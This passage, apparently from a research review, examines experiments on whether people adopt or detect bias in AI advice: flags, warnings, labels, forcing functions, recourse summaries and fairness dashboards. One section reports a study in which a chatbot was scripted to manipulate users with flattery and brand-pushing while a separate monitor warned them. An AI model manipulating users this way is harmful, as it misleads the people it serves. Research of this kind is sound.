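| Clinicians | African-American and white | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim and religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African-American and white | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim and religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

People who decided alone showed no significant bias. Biased recommendations made both clinicians and non-experts more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men, and clinical experience did not significantly reduce this effect. With biased flags, the differences between groups were again not significant.

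The evidence that flags do better than recommendations is stronger for religion than for race. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the difference between flags and recommendations is statistically significant for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts, but not for African-American men.

Flags reduced the harm without making the bias easier to see. Each participant read eight different situations, and each man had one race and one religion, so nobody could compare the model's advice on two men who differed only in race. People gave less weight to advice worded as a flag, even when the advice was good. A recommendation from the unbiased model multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74 among clinicians and 2.87 among non-experts. A flag from the same model multiplied them by 1.57 among clinicians and 1.18 among non-experts, and the effect on non-experts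 was not significant. Non-experts practically ignored flags from either model.

Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues aren't certain why, but they note that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, which may have seemed unreasonable to clinicians. If that is the reason, clinicians might not have ignored a model that flagged too many Muslim men and too few other people, with a normal total.

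The two forms also differed in how much advice they gave. Every call came with a recommendation in one condition, while many came with no advice in the other, so people may have relied less on the flags partly because they received less advice. The study recorded whom people called but not whether those choices were right, so it can't show how many good decisions were lost because the advice was weaker.

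A flag leaves the decision to the user, which helps only if the user is fair, because it also leaves more room for prejudice. The summaries stated race and religion openly, and the researchers acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that this method did not. Employers can also turn a flag back into an instruction. Some criminal courts, for example, turn a defendant's risk score into a specific recommendation about release before trial.

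### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

A designer can also warn people about errors to encourage them to give advice less weight. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments on a made-up disease. "Bias" in their study means that the AI always misjudged one type of tissue sample. These errors did not disadvantage any group of people, but like discriminatory errors, they followed a pattern that users could learn.

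Participants diagnosed patients by judging whether a picture contained more dark or light cells. In the first phase, an AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all with the same 40/60 mix of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone. If they still misjudged the kind of sample that the AI had misjudged, they had adopted its bias. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared people who had used a biased AI with people who had not, and found that those who had used it kept making the AI's mistakes after it was gone.

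The three experiments used different messages:

- In the first, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither.
- In the second, 198 people read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that it can be biased and make mistakes.
- The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never received any advice.

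The table shows how often people misjudged the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Message | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
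| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute compared three groups: one told that an AI was "20% wrong", one given the same information as "80% correct", and one given no figure. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. It did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group at any point, and none of the three groups differed significantly once the AI was off. The data therefore supports a narrower claim than Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising the errors works better.

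The general warning did better in the second experiment, significantly reducing errors across the two phases. In the third experiment, the same warning made little difference while the AI was on, and both groups with AI made at least eight times as many of these errors as people working alone. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group that had never used it, but the warned group did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning kept people from inheriting the bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment on its own doesn't establish that the warning worked.

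Participants made errors even though they knew the AI was not perfect. In the first experiment, people given no figure for the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time. Their guess was closer to the true rate of 17% than those of either informed group, yet they made the most errors. In the third, more than 80% of people in both AI groups reported noticing mistakes. Users who know that a system is wrong about one time in six still don't know which recommendations to reject. With a disclosure that names the disadvantaged group, like the one in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, they at least know which cases to check.

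In the first experiment, the messages did not noticeably affect performance on samples that the AI got right, but the task was so easy that people had little need of the AI. A warning that makes users ignore good advice could do more harm in lending or medicine, where they can't simply count cells. Vicente and Matute also cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a bias warning made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. If every product carried the same general warning, it could not help anyone tell a biased system from a fair one.

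### Advice from a colleague or from an AI

Labeling advice as coming from AI might work as a mild warning, since many people say they distrust AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed a student's exercise that already had an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half read that an algorithm had.

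A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest only one was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's grade} - \text{correct grade}|$$

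They call this the "grading fairness gap", but it measures accuracy. The experiment did not compare groups of students, such as boys and girls.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have a gap of 3. With harsh grades, teachers removed a little over half of the error when they thought the grade came from a colleague and a little under half when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. With lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise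 to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Teachers left more of a harsh grading mistake uncorrected when it was labeled as an AI's, even though on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. The researchers' explanation is that harshness made the AI seem competent, but their evidence is mixed. A statistical analysis attributed much of the effect to the grader's perceived ability, yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

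The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, but not among older, less educated or less technical teachers, though some of these comparisons are uncertain. An employer that asks its most enthusiastic AI users to check the system for bias may be choosing people who defer to it more.

The result could matter for discrimination. If a system graded one group of students too harshly, teachers might correct less of the error than if a colleague had made it. Such an error would probably be harder to catch outside the experiment, because teachers rarely have a checklist of correct answers.

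### Making people decide first or pause

Wording, warnings and labels all leave users free to glance at the advice and accept it. Designs called cognitive forcing functions make that harder. They may hide the advice until the user has chosen an answer, delay it, or require a written reason before the user can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

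Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In their experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary displays of explanations. The designs that reduced it most also tended to be the ones people found frustrating or complex. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, so a company that adopted them might protect applicants better when the employee handling the file enjoys mental effort.

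Forcing designs have the same weakness as flags. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing designs made people follow the AI less when it was right as well as when it was wrong.

Newer evidence is less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate users at set points, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand, and a separate monitor warned users about it. Warnings can come before a task, while someone writes a prompt for an image generator, or at the moment of decision. This experiment compared a briefing beforehand with a warning during the chat, each with and without a writing task that forced people to think about it.

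Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative advice. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate without a warning. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed for the advice, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

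People who received the briefing reported manipulation most often, but they did not follow the advice significantly less. People who received the timely warning followed the advice less, but they were no better at reporting manipulation. As with the flags in the crisis calls, their behaviour improved without any sign that they had recognised the problem.

Manipulation by a chatbot differs from bias against a group. On group bias, *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues on biased AI advice about mental health emergencies, in which forcing designs failed to reduce the bias in people's decisions. This is discouraging because deciding before seeing the advice should have given people a fair starting point. In the similar experiment by Adam and colleagues, people who had no AI made unbiased decisions.

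One possible reason is that people give up a first answer easily when they are unsure of it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students answer visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the two disagreed, students with the least confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those with the most confidence switched 36% of the time. Confidence is a poor guide to who should switch, since a confident person may be wrong. Because every student answered first, the study can't show whether answering first helped.

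### Explanations or confidence scores

In the same study, students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. When an explanation followed, accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

A designer could instead show a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. This indicates how confident the model is but not why. Cohen and colleagues compared the two in further experiments, one with 100 students solving visual puzzles and the other with 80 students answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each student saw one type of display, and the AI answered six of the ten questions correctly. "Errors caught" is the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one.

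| Task | Display | Correct AI answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Answer and AI-written explanation | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles | Answer and confidence scores | 76% | 38% |
| Logic questions | Answer only | 63% | 28% |
| Logic questions | Answer and AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% |
| Logic questions | Answer and expert-written explanation | 68% | 36% |
| Logic questions | Answer and confidence scores | 55% | 35% |

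On the puzzles, people caught errors much more often with confidence scores than with explanations, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.055 for errors caught). Overall accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the kinds of AI help, compared with 24.6% without any.

On the logic questions, students who saw AI-written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answer and 47.0% for those who saw confidence scores. The explanation group was the only one to do better than the AI's own 60%. The result for errors caught is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake.

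The researchers suggest that a written argument suits a written problem because a reader can check each step against the question, which is hard to do when a paragraph describes a pattern of shapes. However, the two experiments used different AI models, and the model for the logic questions often gave very high confidence to wrong answers, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions together with AI, had similar results. Confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

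None of these experiments tested bias against a group. For detecting such bias, confidence scores have the further problem that a model can be more confident in a biased decision than in the one it would have made without the bias. The invented lending model gave the applicant from the women's college a 36% chance of repaying, so it was 64% confident in refusing her. If the same application had listed a co-ed college, the model would have been 58% confident in approving her. A loan officer who double-checked only the least certain advice would look at the approval first and might never reach the refusal.

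## Can summaries of many cases show bias that single explanations miss?

Confidence scores and most explanations describe one case at a time, and some biases don't show up in any single case. Suppose a lender refuses six people and truthfully tells each of them how much more they would have to earn to get the loan:

| Group | Extra income needed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000, $5,000, $6,000 | $5,000 |
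| B | $12,000, $15,000, $18,000 | $15,000 |

None of these counterfactual explanations mentions a group, so a loan officer who reads that one applicant needs another $12,000 to be approved has no reason to suspect bias. But the averages show that refused applicants in group B need three times as much additional money as those in group A.

Recourse is a person's ability to reverse a model's unfavourable decision by changing something about themselves. A model has a recourse bias if the necessary change is harder for one group than for another.

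The averages don't show why group B needs a larger increase in income. The lender might require an income of $40,000 from everyone, and the people in group B earned less. Or all six people might earn $25,000, and the model's cut-off would be about $30,000 for group A and $40,000 for group B. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that a gap in recourse can arise without intentional discrimination, when a model's cut-off interacts with existing differences between groups.

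### Putting a price on a change

Comparing $5,000 of income with two more years in a job requires a common unit. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) divides each numerical input into ten equal intervals and counts each interval a person has to move as one unit. Switching categories also counts as one unit, so a change of employment category counts the same as getting a telephone.

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, propose asking experts which of two inputs is harder to change. If $p_{ij}$ is the share who say that input $i$ is harder than input $j$, the costs $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ satisfy

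$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

If 90% of experts say that raising one's income is harder than opening another bank account, the difficulty score for raising income is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher than the score for opening an account. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the experts' answers at random.

Neither scale accounts for who has to make the change. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, give the example of advice to retake a standardised test, which is a small burden for a student who can afford tutoring and a large one for a student who can't. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) found in partly simulated loan data that ignoring what individuals can change may hide gaps between groups. People also don't always prefer the smallest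 change. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 online workers preferred the explanation closest to the original case 64% of the time.

### How GLOBE-CE summarises a group

GLOBE-CE describes a whole group with one direction of change, such as "earn more and borrow less", and lets the distance vary from person to person.

1. The program takes the people in the group whom the model refused.
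2. It tries many random directions of change, all with the same cost, and keeps the one that reverses the most decisions.
3. It moves each person along that direction in small steps and records the first point at which the decision flips.
4. It does the same for the other group and compares the results.

If $x$ is a person's data, $\delta$ is the direction and $f$ is the model, the third step finds

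$$k_{\min}(x) = \min\{k \ge 0 : f(x + k\delta) = \text{approve}\}$$

In the loan example, let the direction be $1,000 of extra income. The values of $k$ are then 4, 5 and 6 for group A and 12, 15 and 18 for group B. The user compares the groups' coverage (the share of refused people whose decision flips) and the average income increase those people need. If nobody can realistically raise their income by more than $10,000, coverage is 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

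Earlier methods applied the same fixed change to everyone in a group. In group A, that change would have to be $6,000 to work for all three people, although two of them need less. A $5,000 change would work for only two of them.

Categories need an extra step because nobody can be 40% of the way from renting to owning a home. The program stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, adds $k\delta$ to the row, and picks whichever category then has the largest number. A person in category $i$ switches to the target category $t$ once

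$$k > \frac{1}{\delta_t - \delta_i}$$

With $\delta_t = 0.5$ and $\delta_i = 0.1$, the switch happens when $k$ exceeds 2.5. As $k$ grows, more categories switch, so the user can read the direction as a growing list of if–then rules. In German credit data, one rule about account status reversed 33.5% of refusals. Two more account rules brought the total to 81.2%, and rules about telephones and employment brought it to 93.9%.

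### How a poor search can invent or hide a bias

A comparison between groups is only as good as the search behind it. If the program overlooks a cheaper change, it overstates the cost. If it finds changes for only some people, the average may describe an unusual few. Ley and colleagues show that either fault can create a bias on the screen or conceal a real one, as in these invented cases with three people in each group:

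| Fault | True costs, group A | True costs, group B | Averages on the screen | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks cheaper changes for B | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 and 9 | Invents a bias |
| Overlooks cheaper changes for A | 5, 5, 5 | 15, 15, 15 | 15 and 15 | Hides a bias |
| Covers only the easiest case in A and the hardest in B | 5, 15, 25 | 5, 15, 25 | 5 and 25 | Invents a bias |
| Covers all of A but only the easiest case in B | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 15, 25 | 5 and 5 | Hides a bias |

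These faults occur in practice. Ley and colleagues ran GLOBE-CE and AReS, Rawal and Lakkaraju's older tool, on a neural network trained on home-equity credit data. AReS found changes for 5.4% of the refused applicants in almost three hours, while GLOBE-CE found them for 93% in five seconds. Ley and colleagues had written their own version of AReS, but *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, also found that AReS often fails. GLOBE-CE's changes nearly always reversed the prediction, while those from AReS did so 17% of the time on US census data.

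A change that reverses the prediction may still be impossible to make. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) checked whether people could reach the suggested changes through small, realistic steps, which ruled out getting younger or changing race, for example. On the census data, 16% of AReS's suggestions passed this check, compared with only 0.24% of GLOBE-CE's. Comparing the average difficulty of suggested changes means little if almost nobody could make them.

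### What the user receives

Three newer tools take different approaches. FACEGroup (Fragkathoulas and colleagues) allows only feasible changes. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses a tool called FACTS to search for small subgroups with unequal recourse. *FALE* (Giannopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2023) plots gaps in the decisions and doesn't use recourse.

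| Tool | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| AReS | A short set of if–then rules for each subgroup, such as "if female: if no savings, then savings" |
| GLOBE-CE | A direction of change for each group, with the coverage and the cost |
| FACTS | A ranked list of subgroups, with the changes that work for men and for women and a line naming the group that is worse off |
| FACEGroup | Subgroups that share the same feasible changes, with the number and cost of the changes needed to cover everyone |
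| FALE | A line showing how the gap in decisions varies with age, education or working hours, with bars for the number of people |

FACTS addresses a weakness of averages, which one extreme case can distort. Kavouras and colleagues imagine ten employees whom a system refuses promotion, five of each race. The effort needed to reverse the decision has an average score of 2.0 for one race and 2.2 for the other, but one person with a score of 6 raises the second average. If any score above 2 is unrealistic, 80% of the second group can still get promoted, compared with 60% of the first. The bias is then against the first group, although the averages suggest a small bias against the second.

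On the census data, where the model predicts who has a high income, FACTS picked out married, full-time clerical workers. Working overtime in a managerial job would change the prediction for 72% of the men. For the women, the screen showed "No recourses for this subgroup". This means that no single change worked for at least 70% of the women, a threshold the researchers had set. Some women could still have changed their prediction, so a user could easily misread the message.

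The ranking also depends heavily on the definition of fairness. One subgroup, never-married white people in their forties, ranked first under one definition, with a bias against men. It was perfectly fair under four other definitions and ranked 2,950th under another. Getting married was the change that worked for 70% of the women in this subgroup. This is poor advice, but an auditor can see from it that marital status affects the model's output. The list contains more than 10,000 subgroups, many of them small, so some of the large gaps near the top are probably due to chance.

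FACEGroup builds a network of real people from the data and links two people if one could become like the other in a small, feasible step. A refused person has recourse if a chain of links leads to someone the model approved. Each separate cluster in the network is treated as a subgroup. In the census data, the clusters of Black women and Black men needed larger changes than other clusters of the same gender, which a comparison of all women with all men would have hidden. However, the audit left out people who had no feasible change, and they may be the worst off.

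FALE shows where a gap in decisions is concentrated. To measure the effect of age, it sets everyone in an age band to the youngest age in that band, measures the gap between men and women, and repeats this with the oldest age. If the gap is 15 points at 30 and 19 points at 40, the line on the plot rises by 4 points across that band. In the census data, the model favoured men by 17.7 points overall, and the gap was larger among middle-aged people. The bars show when a band contains few people, so the user can see which results may be less reliable.

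### Did people find the bias?

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on a model that required people of one race to change twice as many inputs. Of the participants who saw AReS's rules, 90% noticed a bias and 70% described it correctly. Of those who saw averages of single explanations, 20% noticed a bias and nobody described it correctly. But the biased model was itself a set of if–then rules in AReS's format, which made it unusually easy for AReS to summarise. In follow-up tests with 36 more people, 89% noticed bias in a neural network with AReS, compared with 44% with the averages. For a logistic regression, 89% noticed it with either display.

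Ley and colleagues compared AReS with GLOBE-CE on 24 people with a background in AI. After a short tutorial, participants saw summaries of two biased models, said whether recourse was biased, and explained why. One model was a decision tree with these rules:

| Refused people | Change needed | Cost | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Get a job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Get healthcare | 1 | 10% |
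| Women | Get a job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Get healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The recourse bias is against men. Refused men need $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9$ changes on average, while refused women need $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$. The rules alone suggest a bias against women, who may need three changes where men need two, but they don't show that only 10% of refused women need all three.

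The other model made credit decisions, and the researchers had raised the cost of recourse for an invented group of "foreign workers". The model was simple enough for them to calculate the true minimum costs, and the costs GLOBE-CE found were close to these.

The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the basic concepts and kept the groups equal in size, which left 16 participants:

| Model | Summary | Said there was a bias | Described it correctly |
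|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Decision tree | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Credit model | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Credit model | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the decision tree, the same number of people in each group said there was a bias, but nobody who saw AReS's summary gave the right reason. A study that asked only whether there was a bias would have found no difference between the groups.

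Both groups saw the same rules for the decision tree, but only the GLOBE-CE group also saw the costs and shares. That result therefore supports showing how many people each rule affects, rather than GLOBE-CE's way of searching. A designer could add those numbers to AReS. The credit model tested the search more directly, but the difference in correct descriptions there was not significant by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples (p ≈ 0.08). The difference for the decision tree was significant by the same test (p ≈ 0.001).

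Both models in the study were biased, so it can't show how often GLOBE-CE would lead people to see bias in a fair model. Seven of the 24 participants failed the question about basic concepts despite their AI background and the tutorial, so people without training would probably struggle more. Participants made no decisions about applicants, so the study tested only whether they noticed the bias.

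Rawal and Lakkaraju themselves warn that AReS can hide real biases or show ones that don't exist. They recommend running it several times with different settings and treating its output as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

### When decisions and recourse point in opposite directions

The decision tree was biased against women in its decisions and against men in its recourse, meaning the changes a refused person would need to make to be accepted. This can happen when a model refuses many women who narrowly miss the cut-off and fewer men who miss it by a long way. A user who sees only the size of those changes might conclude that the model favours women.

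Barrainkua and colleagues combine the two by averaging the cost over everyone in a group, with a cost of zero for people the model approves:

$$C_s = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{refused, group } s] \times (1 - \text{approval rate}_s)$$

Suppose the decision tree refuses 80% of women and 40% of men. The average burden is then $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ across all women and $1.9 \times 0.4 = 0.76$ across all men. Women now carry the larger burden, although each refused woman needs a smaller change to be accepted than each refused man.

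Another proposed measure, social burden, counts only people who deserved approval, such as applicants who would have repaid. If the model refuses them, the mistake is the model's, but they have to make up for it. Calculating social burden requires data on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which lenders rarely have.

The census data show a pattern similar to the decision tree's. Giannopoulos and colleagues examined a model that favoured men in its predictions. Fragkathoulas and colleagues audited a similar model and found that covering every man took 12 different changes and a maximum cost of 1.04, compared with 9 changes and 0.93 for women. The two teams trained their models separately, so the comparison is rough.

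Researchers disagree on which gap matters most. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), some want to equalise the total cost of recourse, some look at the extra cost of keeping changes simple and realistic, and others want to measure gaps in recourse and in predictions together.

### Linking the summary to the single case

A newer approach estimates the bias in each decision, and these estimates can be averaged to show bias between groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how far proxies for a protected attribute moved each person's score. In the census data, proxies for sex raised the scores of the favoured group by 7.49 points on average and lowered those of the other group by 7.95. The resulting 15.44-point gap is consistent with the 17-point gap in favourable predictions. A recruiter who saw "−8 points" beside an application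 would therefore see that applicant's share of the overall bias.

Other researchers try to make the explanations fairer. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, trained a program to suggest changes that work equally well for different groups and give them a similar number of options. This could help refused applicants, but it may make the model harder to audit. If a lender evens out the suggestions without changing the model, someone who compares the suggestions could miss bias that remains in the decisions.

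### Evidence from lay users

Few experiments test whether people without technical training can use summaries of many cases to find bias. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) compared explanations of single predictions with explanations that covered several at once, but it tested how well people understood the system, not whether they noticed bias.

The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Lay people made fairer decisions when they saw a chart of the AI's overall bias. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with both the advice and the chart, and the different numbers of decisions could account for the result.

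The researchers measured the gap between groups for each participant as an absolute difference, so a gap in either direction counted as bias. Someone who decides about four Black and four white candidates by tossing a coin will rarely deny parole to exactly the same number of each. With 16 of each, chance differences tend to even out. The last column below shows the average gap that coin tosses would produce:

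| Condition | Decisions | Gap in denials by race | Gap in denials by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 22.9 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 11.7 points | 14.0 points |

The gaps shrank almost exactly as they would have if participants had no bias and the chart had no effect. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results, but they appear to have done so. The chart may still have helped, but showing that would require the same number of decisions in every condition.

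## Can people without technical training find bias with a dashboard?

A fairness dashboard lets people explore summaries of different groups on a screen. The user picks an attribute such as age, and the program groups the people in its records by that attribute. It then calculates one or more fairness metrics for each group and shows them as charts or scores, often with the worst-off group at the top. The user doesn't have to count cases or remember earlier decisions, but still has to read the numbers correctly and judge whether a gap between groups is unfair.

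### From data scientists to loan officers

The early dashboards were for specialists. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that lets practitioners test a model in hypothetical situations and compare several fairness metrics with little coding. *FairVis* (2019) focuses on combinations of attributes, because a model can treat women and older people well on average and still treat older women badly. Users can check subgroups they suspect the model treats badly and look through others that the program picks out.

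In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) held workshops with loan officers and data scientists at an Italian bank, then designed a dashboard called FairHIL for both. Data scientists could choose from five metrics, while loan officers got only one, the difference in approval rates between groups. Even so, of the 8 loan officers who tried the prototype, 5 had trouble with the idea of a "target" (the outcome a model predicts) and 4 with "sensitive features" (which include protected attributes).

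Both professions rated FairHIL about equally useful. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone completed tasks successfully, because they considered fairness too subjective. One loan officer called a chart "like a confirmation" of an earlier belief that age mattered more than gender. The officer may have discovered a real pattern or only seen what they expected, and a usefulness rating doesn't show which.

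Other prototypes were aimed more at the general public. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes one that let ordinary people change the weights in a loan model. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained eight fairness metrics to 18 people with no knowledge of AI, who then negotiated a shared choice in teams. Verheyden and colleagues point out that projects like these assumed users understood the metrics. They built their hiring dashboard, FairAware, partly to test that assumption.

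### What FairAware shows

FairAware assesses a program that suggests job vacancies to candidates. The researchers filled it with 10,000 invented candidates so that they would know which groups were worse off. For example, they gave women two fewer skills on average and did the same to people aged 54 or over. The dashboard has four metrics:

| Name on the screen | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Group balance | How far the group's rate of suggestions is from the average rate |
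| Impact ratio | The group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group |
| Consistency | How often the most similar candidates got the same recommendation |
| What-if fairness | The share of candidates whose recommendation would change if, say, their gender were different |

The program converts the four results to a common scale and combines them into an overall fairness score, given as a percentage. Users can change how much each metric counts. The home page shows the three groups with the most bias according to this score, and users can look up any other group or a combination of two attributes. A separate page shows a causal graph, in which arrows connect the attributes and thicker arrows mean stronger relationships.

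Thirty-five HR (human resources) employees and 35 job seekers took part online, in sessions of about 70 minutes. After a tutorial and a test of their understanding, they had three tasks:

1. Choose an attribute and name the group with the most bias.
2. Set the weights of the four metrics to match their own idea of fairness.
3. Find another attribute that might have influenced the bias.

Then they took the same test again.

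In the first task, 42 of the 70 people named the right group. Many of the others seem to have had trouble with the question rather than the ranking. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and eight gave answers that were too vague in other ways. Only four named a wrong group.

HR employees did no better than job seekers, and experience in HR made no difference. Neither tested understanding nor confidence predicted success. Participants who spent more time on the task were more likely to succeed, and successful participants were also somewhat younger. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people need more time with the tool. That is plausible, but the study did not assign participants to spend more or less time, and careful people may both take longer and answer better.

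The result also has no baseline, because nobody attempted the task without the dashboard. The researchers modelled the biases on real disparities that HR employees had described in interviews, so a participant who chose gender could have answered "women" from general knowledge. With only two groups, a random guess would also often be right.

The causal graph was much less successful. Only ten people used its page for the third task, which the page was meant for, and 16 called it the least helpful page. Seven called it the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for that task. Users can also easily read too much into the graph, because an arrow's thickness reflects a correlation, which doesn't by itself show that an attribute caused a group's disadvantage.

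### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the score

The median score on the test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. The gain was statistically significant across all participants but not among HR employees alone. Some of the gain may have come from participants seeing the same questions twice.

Most people can find the worst-off group and still fail the test, because finding the group doesn't require understanding the metrics. The dashboard ranks the groups and colours the results like a traffic light, so the user only has to look for the lowest score. The test was mostly about the metrics themselves. Questions on the overall score carried 72% of the marks, and questions that directly asked for the definition of a metric carried 16%.

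This would be harmless if there were only one sensible way to measure unfairness. But the user's weights can decide which group comes last. Suppose two groups have these invented results, already converted so that 100 is perfectly fair:

| Group | Group balance | Impact ratio | Consistency | What-if fairness | Score, equal weights | Score, 40% each on the first two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
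| Women | 60 | 60 | 95 | 95 | 77.5 | 67 |
| People over 54 | 85 | 85 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 81 |

When all metrics have equal weight, people over 54 rank as worse off. If the user gives group balance and impact ratio 40% each and the other metrics 10% each, women rank as worse off, by 14 points. Neither ranking is a mistake, but a user who doesn't know what the weights do can't tell that the result depends on them.

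In one question on the researchers' test, the same results scored 91% with one set of preset weights and 74% with another. A company could raise its score just by changing the preset.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. Two of the four metrics, group balance and impact ratio, depend on how often a group gets suggestions, so half the score measures much the same thing. A group with the worst possible result on one metric and perfect results on the other three still scores 75%. The score is an average of four different quantities, but during the design of FairAware, someone read 77% as meaning that 77 out of 100 people get fair treatment.

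### Feeling informed

How well participants thought they understood FairAware was only weakly related to their test scores, with a correlation of 0.26 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their self-rated understanding had a higher correlation with how comfortable they already were with fairness metrics (0.51) and with graphs (0.44). By a rough calculation, the difference between 0.51 and 0.26 falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07), so it could be due to chance.

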